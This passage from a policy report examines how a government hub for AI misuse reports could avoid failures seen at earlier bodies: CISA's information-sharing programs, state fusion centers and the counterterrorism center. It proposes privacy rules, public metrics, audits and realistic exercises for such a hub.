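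Clearance counts can mislead anyone judging a hub that shares secrets. The audit found that CISA sent 2,315 classified indicators to a small number of infrastructure partners in 2023. It sent none in 2024 because it had decided that they cost more in technology and labor than "any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that CISA had not measured those successes. Meanwhile, the number of active private-sector clearances rose from 1,819 to 1,991. An overseer who counted clearances would have seen progress in the year that CISA stopped sending classified indicators, though people with clearances could still attend its secret briefings.

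Other agencies described problems that would affect an AI hub directly. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General reported that Commerce and Justice had no way to move indicators from classified to unclassified systems. The Treasury, which now houses Gold Eagle, said declassified reports often arrived without context. Treasury's security operations center did not connect to AIS and got CISA's indicators through an outside aggregator.

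GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* drew on interviews with 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies, including two ISACs. GAO asked open questions, grouped the answers, and reported the six obstacles that at least seven of the 21 had mentioned. Interviews can show which problems are common, but not how long a typical warning takes. One outside body said the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified, which is alarming but is only one case.

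### The Senate investigation of fusion centers

The more than 70 state and local fusion centers are the closest precedent for a hub that collects suspicions about people. In October 2012, a Senate subcommittee published the results of a two-year bipartisan investigation of Homeland Security's work with the centers. The subcommittee reviewed more than 600 unclassified reports covering about a year.

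A Senate subcommittee described the intelligence from U.S. fusion centers as "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely", as quoted in The World's *Fusion data sharing centers are ineffective* (2016). Some reports repeated published material, and most had nothing to do with terrorism. The investigation found no useful contribution to federal counterterrorism, according to Government Executive (2012), and the Department of Homeland Security could estimate only that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on the centers since 2003.

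Poor training was one cause of the problems at fusion centers. Homeland Security officials posted to the centers had received no more than five days of training in intelligence reporting, according to ASIS International's *Problems at Fusion Centers Tied to Poor Training* (2012). One center wrote a report about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books.

The department called the investigation outdated, inaccurate and too narrow. It argued that the subcommittee had looked only at the reports and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials, according to Security Magazine's *Senate report investigates costly DHS fusion centers*. The subcommittee's parent committee also denounced the findings and credited the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". The ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark* criticized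 the committee's statement.

The objection about scope is fair, because a center might have given its local police an excellent warning that never appeared in a report to Washington. But that would not justify the report about the reading list. An AI hub could easily make the same mistake if an untrained analyst forwarded every question about pump software, including those from the university course.

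### Partnerships and intelligence centers

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, had a better reception. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024) drew on briefings from officials, trade groups and companies, so it is closer to a customer survey than an audit. The partnership then had 321 member organizations from 12 of the 16 infrastructure sectors, including water. Those briefers praised the fast, two-way exchange of intelligence after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the committee counted the response to the Log4j flaw as a success.

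They were less happy with how the partnership ran from day to day. The committee wanted clear rules within 60 days on who could take part in sharing, and less time spent on policy discussions. It also suggested a "smart Rolodex", a directory of members' skills to help staff find the right partner quickly. An AI hub would need a similar directory to find, for example, the few people who understand both a particular model and a particular pump controller.

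The partnership's success depended on contractors, whom the government could lose quickly. When a contract expired in July 2025, the number of support contractors from one firm fell from more than 100 to ten, according to an unnamed source quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. These contractors had arranged meetings, written memos and kept up relationships with other agencies. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, which tracks progress on a cyber commission's 2020 recommendations, found that lapsed contracts and weaker liability protection had strained trust between government and industry.

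The National Counterterrorism Center faced its best-known test on December 25, 2009, when a passenger tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that agencies already had several pieces of information about him, including a warning from his father, but that nobody had connected them. A hub could fail the same way even if it had both the intercepted chat and the list of eleven accounts in its files. Overseers should therefore check whether a named analyst is responsible for following up each serious report.

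There is less evidence on the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which ran ODNI's briefings for infrastructure operators. The inspectors general describe the center's role and list the briefings among ODNI's ways of sharing information, but they do not assess whether any operator acted on them. Their report is therefore not enough to judge whether ODNI was right to call the center redundant.

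The table gives rough judgments of whether the problems at these earlier hubs would recur with AI reports.

| Problem | Where it appeared | Would it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Many reports, little value | AIS, state fusion centers | Likely, because popular models produce endless weak suspicions |
| Dependence on one contributor | AIS | Very likely, because there are few frontier developers |
| Late warnings or missing context | AIS, FBI briefings | Likely when the context is classified |
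| Unclear membership or purpose | Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Likely while several agencies share the work |
| Poorly trained staff | State fusion centers | Less likely at developers, but quite possible inside the hub |
| Sudden loss of staff | Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Likely, because few officials understand frontier models |
| Nobody responsible for connecting reports | Counterterrorism center | Likely unless the hub assigns each serious case to someone |

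### Privacy and civil liberties

AIS has a sensible basic safeguard in which software checks each item for personal information and sends anything doubtful to a person for review. Officials at all seven departments and offices told the inspectors general that they had not shared unrelated personal information, had received no notices about failing to remove any, and knew of no harm to anyone's privacy.

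The inspectors general tested some examples, but these findings rest largely on what officials told them. A lack of complaints is weak evidence, because people rarely know that an agency has shared their information. The 2015 sharing act requires the government to notify Americans whose personal information it has shared in violation of the act, but only if it learns of the violation.

AI reports could be much more intrusive than lists of internet addresses, because a conversation with a chatbot may include someone's medical history, political views or unpublished work. The developer in the water case should therefore send only the questions about the pump program. The hub could keep account holders' names sealed until an official records a specific reason to open them. If an account holder turned out to be a student, the hub should delete the student's details and tell everyone who had received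 them to do the same.

The reading-list case suggests a further rule, that no report may rest only on lawful speech, religion or political activity. An inspector general could check compliance by reading a random sample of reports each year and publishing the share that had no clear link to a threat. The check must include reading the reports because analysts can ignore a well-written rule against collecting irrelevant information.

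The hub should also record when officials use its reports in criminal cases. The Justice Department told the inspectors general that it does not track how often prosecutors use information shared under the 2015 act. Senior prosecutors could not recall any case where such information had served as evidence. That may reassure companies, but a log would be more reliable than prosecutors' memories.

### What outsiders can check

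Inspectors general can read secret files and question staff, so they are best placed to check whether a hub's figures are true. But the 2015 act requires their joint reviews of information sharing, and that requirement would end if Congress let the act expire. A law creating a hub should include its own audit requirement, with unclassified findings for the public.

Congressional committees can also see classified material, but access alone does not guarantee good oversight. Both houses missed some of the fusion centers' worst problems despite hearings, briefings, site visits and thousands of pages of department assessments, according to POGO's *Senate report silent on fusion center reliance on contractors*. The Office of Senator Tom Coburn reported that senior department officials had known about the problems. The subcommittee's investigators made progress by reading what the centers had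 written. Committees overseeing an AI hub should likewise have staff with security clearances who can choose reports at random and trace them from arrival to any resulting warning.

CNAS recommends regular reports to Congress on AI's national security risks and a formal review after each serious incident. Both would help, though someone outside the hub should lead any review of the hub's own mistakes.

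The public could check less, but more than it can now. A hub could publish these figures every six months without naming any product or attacker:

- the number of urgent reports, and the share that led to a usable warning within 48 hours
- the share of reports that came from the largest contributor
- the share of reporters who received a useful answer
- the number of reports that auditors found had no clear link to a threat

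Published figures can still mislead by omission, as when the government reported how many software flaws it had disclosed but not how many it had kept secret. An AI hub may also have to publish some figures as ranges so that readers cannot work out which company they came from.

An inspector general could check these statistics by collecting, in confidence, developers' records of when they sent reports and what they got back, then comparing them with the hub's records. The employee in the town could confirm when the warning arrived and whether it made sense.

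### Testing a hub before a crisis

Exercises can reveal some problems before they cause damage. CISA held its first exercise on AI incidents in June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. For four hours, more than 50 specialists from government and industry worked through a simulated attack on a system that used AI, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They looked for opportunities to share information and compared their response procedures.

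CISA used the lessons to draft its AI playbook, then tested the draft in a second exercise with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. Testing a draft procedure this way is good practice because the people who will have to use it can point out what is missing.

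But the first exercise covered incidents that threaten an AI system or other systems it runs or creates, which leaves out misuse like that in the water case. Its main aims also did not include a target for how quickly a warning should reach anyone. Experts discussing a scenario can agree that CISA would call the utility without checking whether anyone has its phone number.

*Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that checklists and response plans are not enough and that agencies need military-style exercises to expose blind spots. A hub needs a similarly realistic test. For example, testers could give a developer a list of eleven invented accounts, without notice on a Friday afternoon, and give the NSA an invented intercepted chat that matched four of them. They would then record when each organization passed the information on, whom it told and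 what it left out.

The testers could add a second company report that only repeats a government tip, to see whether analysts count the tip twice. They could make one essential official unavailable, or cut the hub's support staff to a tenth, as happened to CISA's partnership in 2025. At the end, a real utility employee without a clearance would read the warning and explain what they would disconnect. The testers would need to label every message as an exercise so that nobody shuts down a real pump.

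CISA's advisory committee wanted the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to hold an exercise at least twice a year. That seems a reasonable minimum for an AI hub, with a different scenario each time so that staff cannot memorize the answers. Scoring every exercise by the same rules would show whether the hub was improving. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary by Kathy Hsu, proposes shared criteria so that agencies and infrastructure operators can show they can act together on threat intelligence.

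Hersman suggests running exercises on everyday sharing as well as crises, starting while government and companies are still designing the center. Problems are easiest to fix at that stage, such as a developer's best investigator being unable to enter the room or two agencies each expecting the other to call the manufacturer.

Overseers should take part in exercises too. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. A lawmaker who has had to decide with incomplete information may ask better questions about a hub's false alarms.

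Even a realistic exercise cannot measure trust. A company that takes part has already agreed to cooperate, and its fictional report does not expose it to lawsuits or bad publicity. Overseers would have to look at real cases to learn whether developers promptly report their own failures.
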